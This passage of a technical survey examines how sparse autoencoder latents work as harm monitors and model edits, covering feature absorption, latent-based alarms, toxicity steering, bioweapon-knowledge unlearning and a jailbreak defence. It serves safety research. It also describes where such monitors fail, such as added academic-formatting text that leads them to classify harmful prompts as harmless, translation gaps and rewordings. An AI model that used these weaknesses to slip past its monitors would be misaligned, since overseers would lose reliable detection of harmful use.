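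Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind study, replied that this experiment was only one of his reasons. Several other attempts to apply SAEs had failed, the few successes seemed rather contrived, and researchers had found several problems with SAEs, including absorption and low sensitivity. He also argued that people want to detect harmful intent. He would have been satisfied if the SAEs had come close to the dense probe. The size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not captured the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs were poor.

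The objection matters little for monitoring, because a monitor that relies on a single harm latent needs that latent to detect harm, however good the SAE is as a whole. But Marks is right that the failure doesn't prove the SAE is flawed. If a model has no general concept of harm, no single latent would pass DeepMind's test, even in an SAE with a perfect latent for each of 50 kinds of harm, and absorption would not be the cause.

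Another participant in the exchange with Marks suggested that a latent might track the model's own notion of harmful intent, which could differ slightly from the benchmark's. If so, a better test might be whether the latent predicts the model's behavior, such as refusing a request. That would be a good way to study the model, but a monitor has to detect what people consider harmful, so such a mismatch would still cause misses.

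### A latent that missed French

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with five standard methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, which ranged from judging grammar to guessing whether a headline appeared on the front page. They tested whether a researcher who already had the standard methods would benefit from adding probes on 16 or 128 latents. To keep the comparison realistic, they chose the method for each task by its validation score and only then looked at the test score.

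With plenty of data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes didn't help on average when data were scarce or one class was rare, and they did no better than a dense probe when some training labels were wrong. Across eight SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, newer designs tended to perform slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

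Kantamneni and colleagues found an unusually clear example of a systematic miss. In one task, a latent detected whether English sentences mentioned a living room with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. They then tried the phrase "living room" in 15 other languages. The latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one.

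Someone who tested this latent only on English would reasonably conclude that it detects mentions of living rooms. The gap may be due to absorption, with a French latent supplying the general living-room direction in its place. Or the latent may just track an English phrase, in which case the label is too broad. Telling these explanations apart would require the kind of test that researchers used for "short".

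Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether accidental patterns explained the failures. They had a language model rank the eight latents in a probe by relevance, using descriptions of each, and kept only the best. Marks had proposed a similar test, but without a language model choosing the latents. Removing the less relevant latents raised the out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on another, much less than the probes had lost when the data changed. The probes failed mainly because the relevant latents themselves did not generalise.

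In another task, one latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences. On examples whose official labels appeared to be wrong, it did considerably better than a dense probe trained on those labels. A single-latent detector is less able to learn the labellers' mistakes. This could be useful for detecting harm, where people often dispute the labels, but the wider experiments with wrong labels showed no such benefit on average.

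Kantamneni and Engels summarised the work in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, where a commenter made an objection similar to Marks's. The commenter argued that even an ideal SAE might do worse than a dense probe, because a task could depend on many features, or on features that the model doesn't represent at the chosen layer. In such cases, a dense probe can combine many weak clues, which a probe on a few latents can't do. Someone replied that the choice of layer could in principle favour dense probes, but doubted that it made much difference.

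### Trials at Anthropic and OpenAI

Most of these tests read only the final token of a text, which puts SAE probes at a disadvantage if the relevant latents fire earlier. Researchers often deal with this by *max-pooling*, or taking each latent's highest activation over the whole text. In the trials by Kantamneni and colleagues, max-pooling increased the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat the baselines from 2.2% to 19.6%. But when they also let the baselines combine information across tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

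Templeton and colleagues had hoped that latents would one day help to detect misuse of biology. Five months later, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team reported a preliminary test of the idea in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). They trained classifiers on many latents at once to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. They also trained the SAEs on extra biology text.

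With max-pooling, the SAE classifiers were about as good as dense probes on prompts written by a language model, and perhaps slightly better. Dense probes were slightly better on prompts written by people. The largest advantage for SAEs was on test prompts translated into other languages or encoded in other formats, where the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the dense probe.

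This is almost the opposite of what happened with the living-room latent. At least some of the biology latents must have fired across languages, and a classifier that uses many latents doesn't depend on any particular one. But Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that weak baselines explain part of the advantage. Anthropic's team had max-pooled the raw activations as well as the latents, which works poorly for raw activations because their individual dimensions usually have no meaning.

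In the Anthropic trial, researchers also found a systematic miss that was not caused by a silent latent. One latent responded to instructions about academic formatting. These were more common in the harmless training prompts, so the SAE classifier had learned to treat them as evidence of harmlessness. When the researchers added such text to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE classifier and the dense probe classified nearly all of them as harmless. The researchers discovered this shared weakness through the readable latent.

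Bricken, Marcus and colleagues also trained a classifier only on the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Surprisingly, it performed about as well as the others. They suggest that the L1 penalty makes latents fire too weakly, which leaves traces of every feature outside the reconstruction. A monitor that uses only latents misses this information. Adding the unreconstructed part to the SAE classifier closed the gap to the dense probe where there was one.

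In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI ran a similar comparison on a version of GPT-4o. They used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for several types of restricted content, and focused on harassment and violence. Their SAE had about 512,000 latents. Max-pooled SAE probes outperformed dense probes on the last token, and worked best with about 1,000 latents. For harassment, ten latents were competitive when there was plenty of training data, so a small set can sometimes be enough.

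In two of four comparisons, SAE probes generalised worse than a dense probe with similar performance on familiar data. This happened when Tillman and Mossing trained the probes on English passages and tested them on other languages. The finding conflicts with Anthropic's translation result, possibly because Tillman and Mossing did not train their SAE on extra text related to the task. It would be unwise to assume that a set of harm latents works across languages without testing it.

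They also repeated the max-pooled test with the latents' scores from before the SAE's cut-off sets weak ones to zero. This made no substantial difference, even though in the spelling experiments the cut-off often set a main latent to zero when its score was still positive. With about 1,000 latents available, others probably carry the same information, but a monitor with a single latent has no such backup.

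*Prompted probing* generalised best. The researchers asked the model whether a passage contained harassment, then trained a dense probe on the activations that followed. This method matched or beat ordinary dense probes in all four comparisons. It requires another run of the model for each passage, as does asking the model and reading its answer, which was already a strong baseline without any labelled data. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) goes further and concludes that monitoring a model's internal states has no advantage over monitoring its behaviour when both raise the same number of false alarms.

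Neither company's trial measured recall on particular subtypes, which would have been difficult with the data available. Tillman and Mossing's test set contained 149 passages with harassment, so a subtype that made up 5% of them would appear only about seven times. Both trials were experiments, and neither described a monitor in use.

### Alarms built on sets of latents

One response to absorption is to monitor many latents and raise an alarm if any of them fires. If the poisoning latent is active whenever the harm latent wrongly fails to fire, monitoring both will catch what the harm latent misses. Aswal and Hudelot (2025) tested rules of this kind on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small open model, in *LLMSymGuard*. They trained an SAE with 8,192 latents and kept 134 that seemed to respond to meaningful content. They tested the rules on 250 harmful prompts, reworded as indirect questions, and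 250 harmless ones.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 134 latents fires | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least eight latents fire on the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| The latents fire at least ten times in total | 70.0% | 23.6% |
| All 134 latents fire | 0% | 0% |

Each additional latent adds its own false alarms. If those alarms were independent and each latent fired on 1.8% of harmless prompts, the first rule would flag 91.2% of those prompts. Requiring eight latents to agree works much better, but it brings back part of the original problem, because only a few latents may respond to a rare subtype.

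Even the best rule would be hard to use as a monitor, because if one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, only about one alarm in 275 would be correct. The figures are probably optimistic, since Aswal and Hudelot chose the settings for each rule by the gap between these same two percentages. But the alternatives they tested missed far more harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model trained to classify unsafe text, caught 39.2% of the harmful prompts with no false alarms.

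The 134 latents overlapped heavily. All of them responded strongly to several categories of harm, and 131 responded to the same broad category, illegal and dangerous activities, which covered many of the training prompts. This isn't good evidence about absorption. The SAE was trained on activations from only the first layer of the model, where representations tend to be simple, and on only 1,500 prompts, all of them harmful. Since harm was present in every prompt, the SAE could reconstruct it with its constant bias term instead of learning a general harm latent.

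Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, got better results with a weighted sum. Their monitor checks each token as a model writes it, and typically uses 32 latents. The underlying model was Qwen3Guard, which its developers had already trained to judge whether text is safe. Fang and colleagues scored each latent $j$ by

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_{\text{safe}}}$$

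where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the latent's highest activation in unsafe or safe samples. They kept the latents with the highest scores, multiplied each one's activation by its score and added up the results.

The monitor's average F1 was 90.8% on prompts and 84.3% on responses, compared with 84.4% and 77.7% for Qwen3Guard, the model it was built on. On prompts, the monitor scored higher on all three benchmarks. On responses, it scored higher only on SafeRLHF, with 88.8% against Qwen3Guard's 63.2%, and was two to four points lower on the other two.

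This formula, like the one in *SAFER*, favours broad latents. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1 on a share $q$ of unsafe samples and never on safe ones. Its score is $\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. A broad latent that covers 80% of unsafe samples scores 2, and a poisoning latent that covers 5% scores about 0.23. The poisoning latent might not rank in the top 32. If it did, it would have to fire almost nine times as strongly as the broad latent to raise the total by the same amount.

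Fang and colleagues say that the samples used to choose the latents need not cover every category of harm, as long as there are enough of them. That works only if the broad latents also fire on the omitted categories, which absorption may prevent. They plotted the precision and recall of individual latents separately for violence, sexual content, privacy and criminal planning. These plots come closer to an audit for absorption than a single overall score does, but a latent could still score well on a category as wide as criminal planning while missing poisoning entirely.

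A description of a latent's range is even less informative. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes one latent that covers virtually every category of harm, from drug purchases to hate speech, alongside narrower ones for disinformation, institutional fraud and social manipulation. But one prompt is enough to count a category as covered, so the latent could appear to cover everything and still miss most cases in each category.

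Dense classifiers aren't always close to perfect either. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained probes with 12.6 million parameters on the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They reached an F1 of 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on Aegis 2.0. Fang and colleagues' 32 latents scored between 81% and 84% on the last two datasets. The comparison is indirect because the models and test conditions differ, but it suggests that a well-chosen set of latents may come close to a dense probe on harder data. The large gap that Smith and colleagues found for single latents may therefore not apply to every monitor that uses an SAE.

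### The same request in different surroundings

Misses can also cluster around individual requests. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) ran 1,000 prompts through 27 SAEs for eight language models. In all 27, adding irrelevant context or changing the format around a request shifted the latents more than small edits to its wording or punctuation. They selected latents that responded strongly and in the same direction across several variants of a prompt, and 95% of those latents' responses to new variants also went in that direction.

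Mei and Ma then trained two linear safety classifiers on latents, one for Gemma 3 4B and one for Llama 3.1 8B, and tested each on altered versions of prompts it had classified correctly. A prompt counted as a recurrent failure if the classifier was wrong on at least two of ten altered versions. The classifier's average score on five other versions predicted these failures with an AUROC of about 0.96 for both models, compared with 0.86 and 0.90 for its score on the original prompt.

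A prompt that came close to failing in one setting tended to fail in others, so results on five versions helped predict results on the other ten. The errors included false alarms as well as missed harm, and Mei and Ma didn't test whether absorption caused them. But the finding makes it less likely that a monitor with several chances to read the same request will eventually catch it. The estimate of one escape in ten million assumed that misses were independent, and rewording a request doesn't make them independent.

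When failures are predictable, people can review the least secure decisions first. Mei and Ma suggest ranking cases by their average score across altered versions to find these decisions. For a classifier that combines many latents, this could identify harmful requests that the classifier only narrowly let through. The ranking would be less useful for a monitor built on one harm latent. If that latent doesn't activate on any version of a harmful request about poisoning, the request scores zero, as a harmless one would, and the ranking can't distinguish them.

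## Editing experiments: what happens when a broad latent is changed

A monitor only reads a latent, whereas an edit changes the activation passed to the model's later layers. A gap in the harm latent always makes a monitor built on it less reliable, but the gap's effect on an edit depends on whether the edit uses the latent's encoder or its decoder column.

### Four edits on one absorbed text

In the fully absorbed toy model, the harm latent's decoder direction is $f_1$ and the poisoning latent's is $f_1 + f_2$. A text about poisoning has the activation $h = f_1 + f_2$, so the harm latent has value 0 and the poisoning latent has value 1.

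Ablating the harm latent replaces a 0 with a 0. The activation stays at $f_1 + f_2$, with the harm direction intact.

Ablating the poisoning latent subtracts everything it writes, which removes the topic of poisoning along with the harm. A model edited this way might also be unable to answer a doctor's questions about antidotes.

On a poisoning text, clamping the harm latent to −1 adds $-f_1$ and leaves $f_2$, as intended. But on a text about some other harm, where $h = f_1$, the same clamp moves the latent from 1 to −1 and leaves $-f_1$. A clamp that exactly cancels the harm in poisoning texts therefore overshoots on everything else.

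Projecting out the harm latent's decoder direction removes whatever the activation contains along $f_1$, regardless of which latent wrote it:

$$h - (h \cdot f_1)\,f_1 = f_2$$

This is also the intended result, and the same operation works on other kinds of harm. The table adds two variants that researchers have used.

| Edit | Other harm ($f_1$) | Poisoning ($f_1 + f_2$) | Harmless text (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
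| Ablate the harm latent | 0 | $f_1 + f_2$ | 0 |
| Ablate the poisoning latent | $f_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Clamp the harm latent to −1 everywhere | $-f_1$ | $f_2$ | $-f_1$ |
| Clamp it to −1 only where it fires | $-f_1$ | $f_1 + f_2$ | 0 |
| Subtract $f_1$ everywhere | 0 | $f_2$ | $-f_1$ |
| Project out $f_1$ | 0 | $f_2$ | 0 |

The algebra extends to partial absorption. If the harm latent is clamped to $c$, the remaining harm component is $c$ on inputs about other harms and $c + \delta$ on inputs about poisoning. Ablation sets $c = 0$, which leaves a share $\delta$ of the harm direction in place on poisoning inputs. In the toy experiment where the parent latent fired at 0.22, ablating it would leave 78% of the parent direction.

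Some studies use mean-ablation, which sets a latent to its average activation on the task. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) distinguishes this from setting the latent to zero. If the harm latent fires at 1 on 80% of harmful texts and is silent on the rest, its average is 0.8. On a poisoning text where the latent is silent, mean-ablation would add 0.8 and raise the harm from 1 to 1.8, the opposite of the intended effect.

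Removing harm from the activations doesn't necessarily make a model safer. The general harm latent that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet helped produce a refusal, so ablating a latent like that could make a model less likely to refuse, and a safety team might prefer to increase it. Clamping the toy harm latent to 2 gives a harm component of 2 on other harm and 3 on poisoning, so the edit is too large on the absorbed texts, whereas ablation has no effect on them.

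Absorption therefore interferes more with edits that depend on the harm latent firing than with edits that use its direction. This holds only if the latent's decoder column is a clean copy of the harm direction, which is true by construction in the toy model.

### Are real decoder directions clean?

Suppose the decoder column has a cosine similarity of $\rho$ with the true harm direction, and the rest of the activation is at right angles to the column. Projecting out the column then leaves a share $1 - \rho^2$ of the harm, which is about 10% when the similarity is 0.95 and about half when it is 0.71.

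In the spelling experiments, latent 6510, the main latent for words that start with S, has a decoder column with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 to the S probe. At face value, this figure means that projecting out the column would leave nearly two-thirds of the S direction in place.

But the low figure may be partly due to the probe. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) represents features by their decoder directions, arguing that weights trained to discriminate may reflect more than the signal of interest. That argument concerns the SAE's encoder, but it also applies to a linear probe. Subtracting an unrelated direction that happens to accompany S words can improve a probe's accuracy, but it would also tilt the probe away from the direction the model uses for S. A similarity of 0.6 could therefore come from an imperfect decoder column, a tilted probe, or both.

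The projection test that Chanin and colleagues ran on "short" is more encouraging. In that case, at least, the information the model used lay along the general direction, so editing that direction should affect the absorbed word. However, they removed the probe's direction rather than latent 6510's, and only from one latent's column. A direct test would project latent 6510's column out of the activation on "short" and check whether the model still names the right letter.

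### Replacing one first letter with another

Chanin and colleagues also tried to make Gemma-2-2B name the wrong first letter. For each word, they zeroed the latent closest to the probe for the true letter. They then chose a new letter at random and raised its corresponding latent to that latent's average activation on words starting with the new letter. They ran this experiment on layers 0 to 9 with Gemma Scope SAEs of both widths.

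On average, edits with the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, substantially lowered the probability of the true letter and raised that of the new one. But the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Success also varied with the original letter and its replacement.

This is roughly what we would expect from absorption. On "short", the S latent is already inactive, so setting it to zero does nothing, and latent 1085 still adds the S direction. The second half of the edit still works because it raises the new letter's latent regardless of its previous value. The activation then contains directions for both letters, and the model may well output the original one.

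Chanin and colleagues did not report whether the unaffected words were the ones on which the main latent did not fire. The latent may instead have fired while other latents represented part of the letter information, or the new letter's average activation may have been too weak to change the model's answer. Sorting the words by whether the main latent fired would be an easy way to find out.

Editing worked better with 16k SAEs than with 65k ones, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150. In the first half of the model, the latents were the best classifiers at a somewhat lower L0, between 25 and 50. One possible reason for the difference is that the editing test doesn't penalise false alarms. Every edited word starts with the letter being removed, so recall matters far more than precision, and recall was higher in less sparse SAEs. False alarms would matter for a harm edit in a deployed model,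 because it would also run on harmless text.

### Reducing toxic language

*Breaking Bad Tokens* comes closest to a comparison of edits that depend on firing with edits that don't. The experiments used GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, at two layers of each model. After discarding irrelevant latents by hand, the researchers had three to eight toxicity latents per layer. They compared four edits:

- ablating the latents;
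- *constant steering*, which subtracts a latent's decoder direction at every token;
- *per-input steering*, which does so throughout a text if the latent passes a threshold on at least one token;
- *per-token steering*, which does so only on the tokens where the latent passes the threshold.

The threshold was a tenth of the latent's maximum observed activation, and the amount subtracted was 0.5 to 2.5 times that maximum. Each model continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and an automatic classifier scored the first 20 tokens of each continuation.

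Ablation lowered the average toxicity score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Constant steering at the highest strengths brought toxicity close to zero in GPT-2 at layer 5 and to 0.11 in Gemma. In GPT-2, per-token steering did worse than per-input steering by 0.05 to 0.12, and both did worse than constant steering. Edits worked better when they depended less on the latents firing.

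That ordering fits absorption, but the size of the edits is a simpler explanation. Ablation can remove only a latent's current contribution, whereas steering at a strength of 2.5 subtracts two and a half times its largest recorded contribution. Constant steering also changes more tokens than conditional steering does. The comparison slightly favoured constant steering, because the researchers tried the latents one at a time and reported the one that worked best.

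Incoherence also inflates the GPT-2 result. At strengths of 1.5 and above, constant steering made almost all of GPT-2's output incoherent, and a toxicity classifier often gives nonsense a low score. The conditional edits largely preserved fluency. Gemma stayed fluent under most of the edits, and in Gemma the conditional edits were nearly as effective as constant steering. Its latents therefore can't have failed to activate very often where they mattered, at least for the kinds of toxicity in this test.

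Other side effects were small. Scores on seven standard benchmarks mostly stayed within the margin of error, and the largest drops were about 6% in GPT-2 and 2% in Gemma. The chat version of Gemma could still explain the history of a swear word or why slurs cause harm, although per-token steering garbled some of the offensive words.

The most informative result for the clean-decoder condition is that, with constant steering, the 65k SAE left toxicity in Gemma 0.062 higher on average than the 16k SAE did. Silent latents can't explain this, because constant steering is applied whether or not a latent fires. The best single direction in the wider SAE must have been a worse match for toxicity as a whole. *Breaking Bad Tokens* attributes the difference to feature splitting, which is plausible because a latent that covers one kind of insult writes a direction for that kind. In the toy model, by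 contrast, the absorbed parent latent keeps a perfect decoder column, so steering with it should work just as well as it did before absorption.

Steering with the sum of the 65k SAE's toxicity directions reduced the difference to 0.01. Several narrow directions may add up to a good general one. But the sum of several directions is usually longer than any one of them, so part of the improvement may have come from stronger steering.

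The main results are averaged over all the prompts, so they don't show whether the edits worked equally well on profanity, vulgarity and derogatory remarks, the three kinds of toxicity the study covered. An edit that removed swearing but left polite contempt alone would look moderately successful on these averages. The paper lists hateful and extremist language among its omissions.

### Removing knowledge of dangerous biology

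Unlearning is an attempt to make a model lose a body of knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) ran an early test of unlearning with SAEs in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They used the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), 1,273 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, they tested only questions that the model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the options, which left 172 for one of their two small Gemma models.

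Their edit clamps a biology latent to a fixed negative value only where it fires. This is the variant in the fourth row of the table above, which misses absorbed texts completely.

The first experiment used a single latent that fires on text about natural selection and adaptation, and a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The latent fired on the question, mostly on the correct answer. Setting it to zero made no noticeable difference, and the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99. The answer began to change only when the latent was clamped to between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model was just as confident in a wrong answer. The latent's highest recorded activation was about 11. With the clamp at about −20, the model no longer got the answer right in 19 of the 24 orderings of the answer choices. Its scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall until the clamp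 went beyond −30.

In this case, ablation failed even though the latent was active, so anyone looking for absorption can't infer from a failed ablation that a latent was silent. Other latents may carry most of the same direction, which would be partial absorption or something like it, or the model may get the answer from information unrelated to this latent.

For the larger test, Farrell and colleagues chose latents that were often active on text about bioweapons but rarely on Wikipedia text. They used a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 with 16k latents and an L0 of about 59, apparently the same one in which the S latent misses "short". Clamping 10 to 20 latents removed a significant share of the model's knowledge of bioweapons. But it did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects than Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method that fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations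 on dangerous text. On ordinary web text, the SAE edit did less damage than RMU.

They also tested what the decoder directions contribute. Whenever a biology latent fired, they clamped a randomly chosen latent instead, so the encoder still determined when the edit happened but the direction was arbitrary. This made unlearning much weaker in Gemma 2 2B, but it worked as well as before in the older Gemma 2B. The biology latents in the older model may therefore have served only as a detector, with the large negative clamp disrupting whatever the model was doing when they fired. Such an edit acts only where the latents fire, so absorption, which lowers their recall, would limit it as much as it limits a monitor.

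In a follow-up, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) deliberately used separate latents for detection and disruption. When any of ten biology latents passes a threshold, their *refusal clamp* sets a different latent, labelled as related to refusal, to −500. They compared this with RMU and with an ordinary clamp on the biology latents. The right-hand column gives accuracy on a mix of history, geography, ageing and computer science.

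| Method | Dangerous biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Ordinary clamp, five latents | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal clamp, ten latents | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the refusal clamp removed nearly all the measured knowledge. This result is odd because a large *negative* push on a refusal latent should make the model less inclined to refuse. The most likely explanation is that the clamp disrupted the model. When Khoriaty and colleagues attacked the edited model with suffixes optimised to extract an answer, it produced gibberish, as did the RMU model. They regard this attack as preliminary.

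The result also limits how large the gap in the ten latents' coverage can be. If the model scores 25% on questions that trigger the clamp and its original 58.6% on the rest, an overall score of 27.2% means that only about 6.5% of the questions didn't trigger it. This estimate would be too low if the disrupted model did worse than chance, for example by always choosing an option that is rarely correct, but the ten latents still covered this benchmark well.

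But 6.5% of 1,273 questions is about 83, which could include every question on a small topic. Farrell and colleagues list bioterrorism, genetics, viral vectors, dual-use virology and enhanced pandemic pathogens among the subjects of the questions. Neither study's main results include separate scores for these subjects. Such scores would show whether the surviving knowledge was scattered at random or concentrated in one subject. If it was concentrated, checking whether the ten latents fired on those questions would show whether the latents missed the subject or fired without the edit removing the knowledge.

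### Resisting jailbreaks with a fixed vector

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) developed a defence called CC-Delta, which selects latents by how a jailbreak changes their activations rather than by their labels. It takes a harmful request and the same request wrapped in a jailbreak, and compares each latent's average activation on the words the two prompts share. A statistical test identifies the latents that shift consistently across many such pairs. The defence then moves the highest-ranked ones back towards their values without the jailbreak.

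For latent $j$, let $\Delta_j$ be the average shift and $d_j$ the decoder column. CC-Delta adds $\alpha \Delta_j$ to the activation of each selected latent at every ordinary token, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The SAE's reconstruction error is added back, and since decoding is linear apart from a constant, the whole procedure reduces to

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \sum_{j \in S} \Delta_j\, d_j$$

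where $S$ is the set of selected latents. The sum is the same for every token, so Assogba and colleagues can calculate it once and dispense with the SAE. They confirmed that the two versions give practically identical activations, and the short version avoids a 13- to 29-fold increase in the time the step takes per token.

The edit therefore doesn't depend on any latent firing when the model is in use. All 25 of the highest-ranked latents for Llama 3.1 8B were weaker under the jailbreaks, and only six fired at all on the jailbroken training prompts. A defence triggered by these latents would seldom have acted. The jailbreaks suppressed the latents in this case, but an edit that depends on a latent firing would also miss inputs where absorption keeps it from firing.

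Choosing latents by their descriptions would have failed too. One of the 25 is described as being about freedom of speech, but others are described as being about musicians, health-conscious drinks and Java classes. Assogba and colleagues found it hard to explain the model's behaviour from these descriptions.

The defence was trained on five attacks, then tested on 404 different harmful requests under those five attacks and seven others. Safety is 100 minus the average harmfulness score that two automatic judges gave the responses. The table gives results at settings where none of three measures of usefulness (knowledge, instruction following and fluency) fell by more than about ten points. *Dense steering* adds an average difference calculated directly from the activations, without an SAE.

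| Model | Safety, no defence | CC-Delta | Dense steering | Reminder in the prompt | Instruction following, before and after CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 65.7 to 56.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 81.1 to 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 84.5 to 77.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 80.2 to 72.8 |

CC-Delta beat dense steering on all four models, though only narrowly on Gemma 2 9B. On Llama, however, reminding the model to be responsible worked better and barely reduced its usefulness. Stronger settings raised CC-Delta's safety score to about 99 on every model but cut fluency to between 0 and 20 out of 100. At moderate strengths, most of the loss was in instruction following, while compliance with harmless requests that sound harmful declined more slowly.

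OpenAI's moderation service, an external filter applied to the prompts, was also competitive, raising safety to between 79 and 84 on the same attacks. This comparison favors the filter because it doesn't count any harmless prompts that the filter would block. CC-Delta did better against an adaptive attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, if a larger loss of up to 25 points on any measure was acceptable. Safety then rose from between 17 and 22 to between 34 and 68, while the filter reached 36 to 39.

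Effective defence often required tens or hundreds of latents. Assogba and colleagues think this explains some earlier disappointments with SAE steering, in which researchers edited a few latents and trusted their descriptions. One example they give is O'Brien and colleagues, who amplified latents associated with refusal in 2024. Refusals increased, but the model's general performance fell substantially. Another is AxBench, a steering benchmark on which Wu, Arora and colleagues reported in 2025 that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* has since argued that SAEs can outperform those baselines. That dispute is about the quality of the directions, and settling it would reveal little about whether the latents activate when they should.

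Assogba and colleagues tested the CC-Delta defence with 13 Gemma Scope SAEs of differing sparsity and found no consistent relationship between L0 and how well it worked. In the spelling tests, absorption varied strongly with L0, and so did the success of swapping letters, an edit that relied partly on latents firing. If absorption also damaged CC-Delta, its results should probably have varied in a similar way. The lack of a consistent relationship is further evidence for the distinction between editing a direction and relying on firing, but it is indirect, because other effects of L0 could have cancelled out the effect of absorption.

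The ranking still favours broad latents. Assogba and colleagues score each latent by the median of its shifts divided by their standard deviation. If the median covers every pair, as their formula implies, a latent that shifts in fewer than half of the pairs scores zero, so a poisoning latent would almost never qualify. This is less serious than it was for the monitors, because CC-Delta adds the same vector to every request, including those about poisoning. The defence could still fail on poisoning if the broad directions in that vector don't affect how the model handles such requests.

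In the published results, the defence carries over from the five attacks used in training to others, including some that rewrite the whole request. The results are split by type of attack but not by type of harm, so it is unclear whether the defence protects equally well against requests about poisons, fraud and hate speech.

### Telling absorption from a weak edit

An edit to the harm latent may fail on poisoning because of absorption, because the edit is too weak, or because the latent's direction never covered poisoning. Researchers could help distinguish these causes by ablating the latent in one experiment, projecting out its decoder direction in another, and comparing the results across subtypes of harm. The table gives the results expected from the toy algebra for each edit.

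| Explanation | Ablating the latent | Projecting out its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption with a clean decoder column | Works on other harm, fails on poisoning | Works on both |
| The model has other routes to the same output | Weak on both | Weak on both |
| The direction doesn't cover poisoning | Works on other harm, fails on poisoning | Works on other harm, fails on poisoning |

An overall average can't distinguish the first row from the third, and researchers relying on it could easily mistake either for the second. A breakdown by subtype makes the first row stand out. Researchers could then confirm that case by running the projection test used for "short" on the poisoning latent.

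Projection is a better comparison for ablation here than steering is, because steering requires researchers to choose the size of the edit. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* treats steering as an edit of fixed size, whereas the size of an ablation depends on how strongly the latent was firing. If researchers compare ablation with steering at twice a latent's maximum activation, the two edits differ both in size and in whether that size depends on the latent's firing.

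*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) investigates whether simple statistics can predict how steering a latent will behave before any edit is run. These statistics include the geometry of the latent's decoder column and how often it fires together with other latents. Absorption would probably make the co-firing statistic misleading. A fully absorbed harm latent never fires together with the poisoning latent, so their activations don't show that they share a direction. Their decoder columns do show this, though in real SAEs the overlap can be as small as it was for "short".

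Existing test sets may be too small to break results down by specific topic. The 4,848 prompts in the CC-Delta tests came from 404 requests, each rewritten with 12 attacks. If 2% of the requests were about poisoning, that would be only about eight requests, and the 12 versions of each would provide more information about the attacks than about poisoning.

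## Comparative tests of remedies

The easiest way to reduce absorption would be to choose a narrower SAE or a less sparse one (with a higher L0). These SAEs generally show less absorption, but their latents are worse in other ways. Other remedies change how the SAE trains or repair only the detector that relies on it.

### Why a different width or L0 isn't enough

In the spelling experiments, absorption disappeared in a TopK SAE with an L0 of 640, but its main latents also fired on words starting with many other letters. Toy models in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) may explain this, because their latents mix correlated features when L0 is higher or lower than the average number of features present. Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise between their metrics, but they don't claim that absorption stops in that range.

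Narrowing the SAE leads to a different error, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call feature hedging (*Feature Hedging*, 2025). An SAE with room for a harm latent but not for a poisoning latent can lower its squared error by mixing some of the poisoning direction into the harm latent.

The size of the mixture is easy to work out in the simplest case. Suppose the SAE has one latent, which uses the direction $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$ for both its encoder and its decoder, where $f_1$ is harm and $f_2$ is poisoning. With $p_{10}$ and $p_{11}$ as before, the expected squared error is

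$$p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

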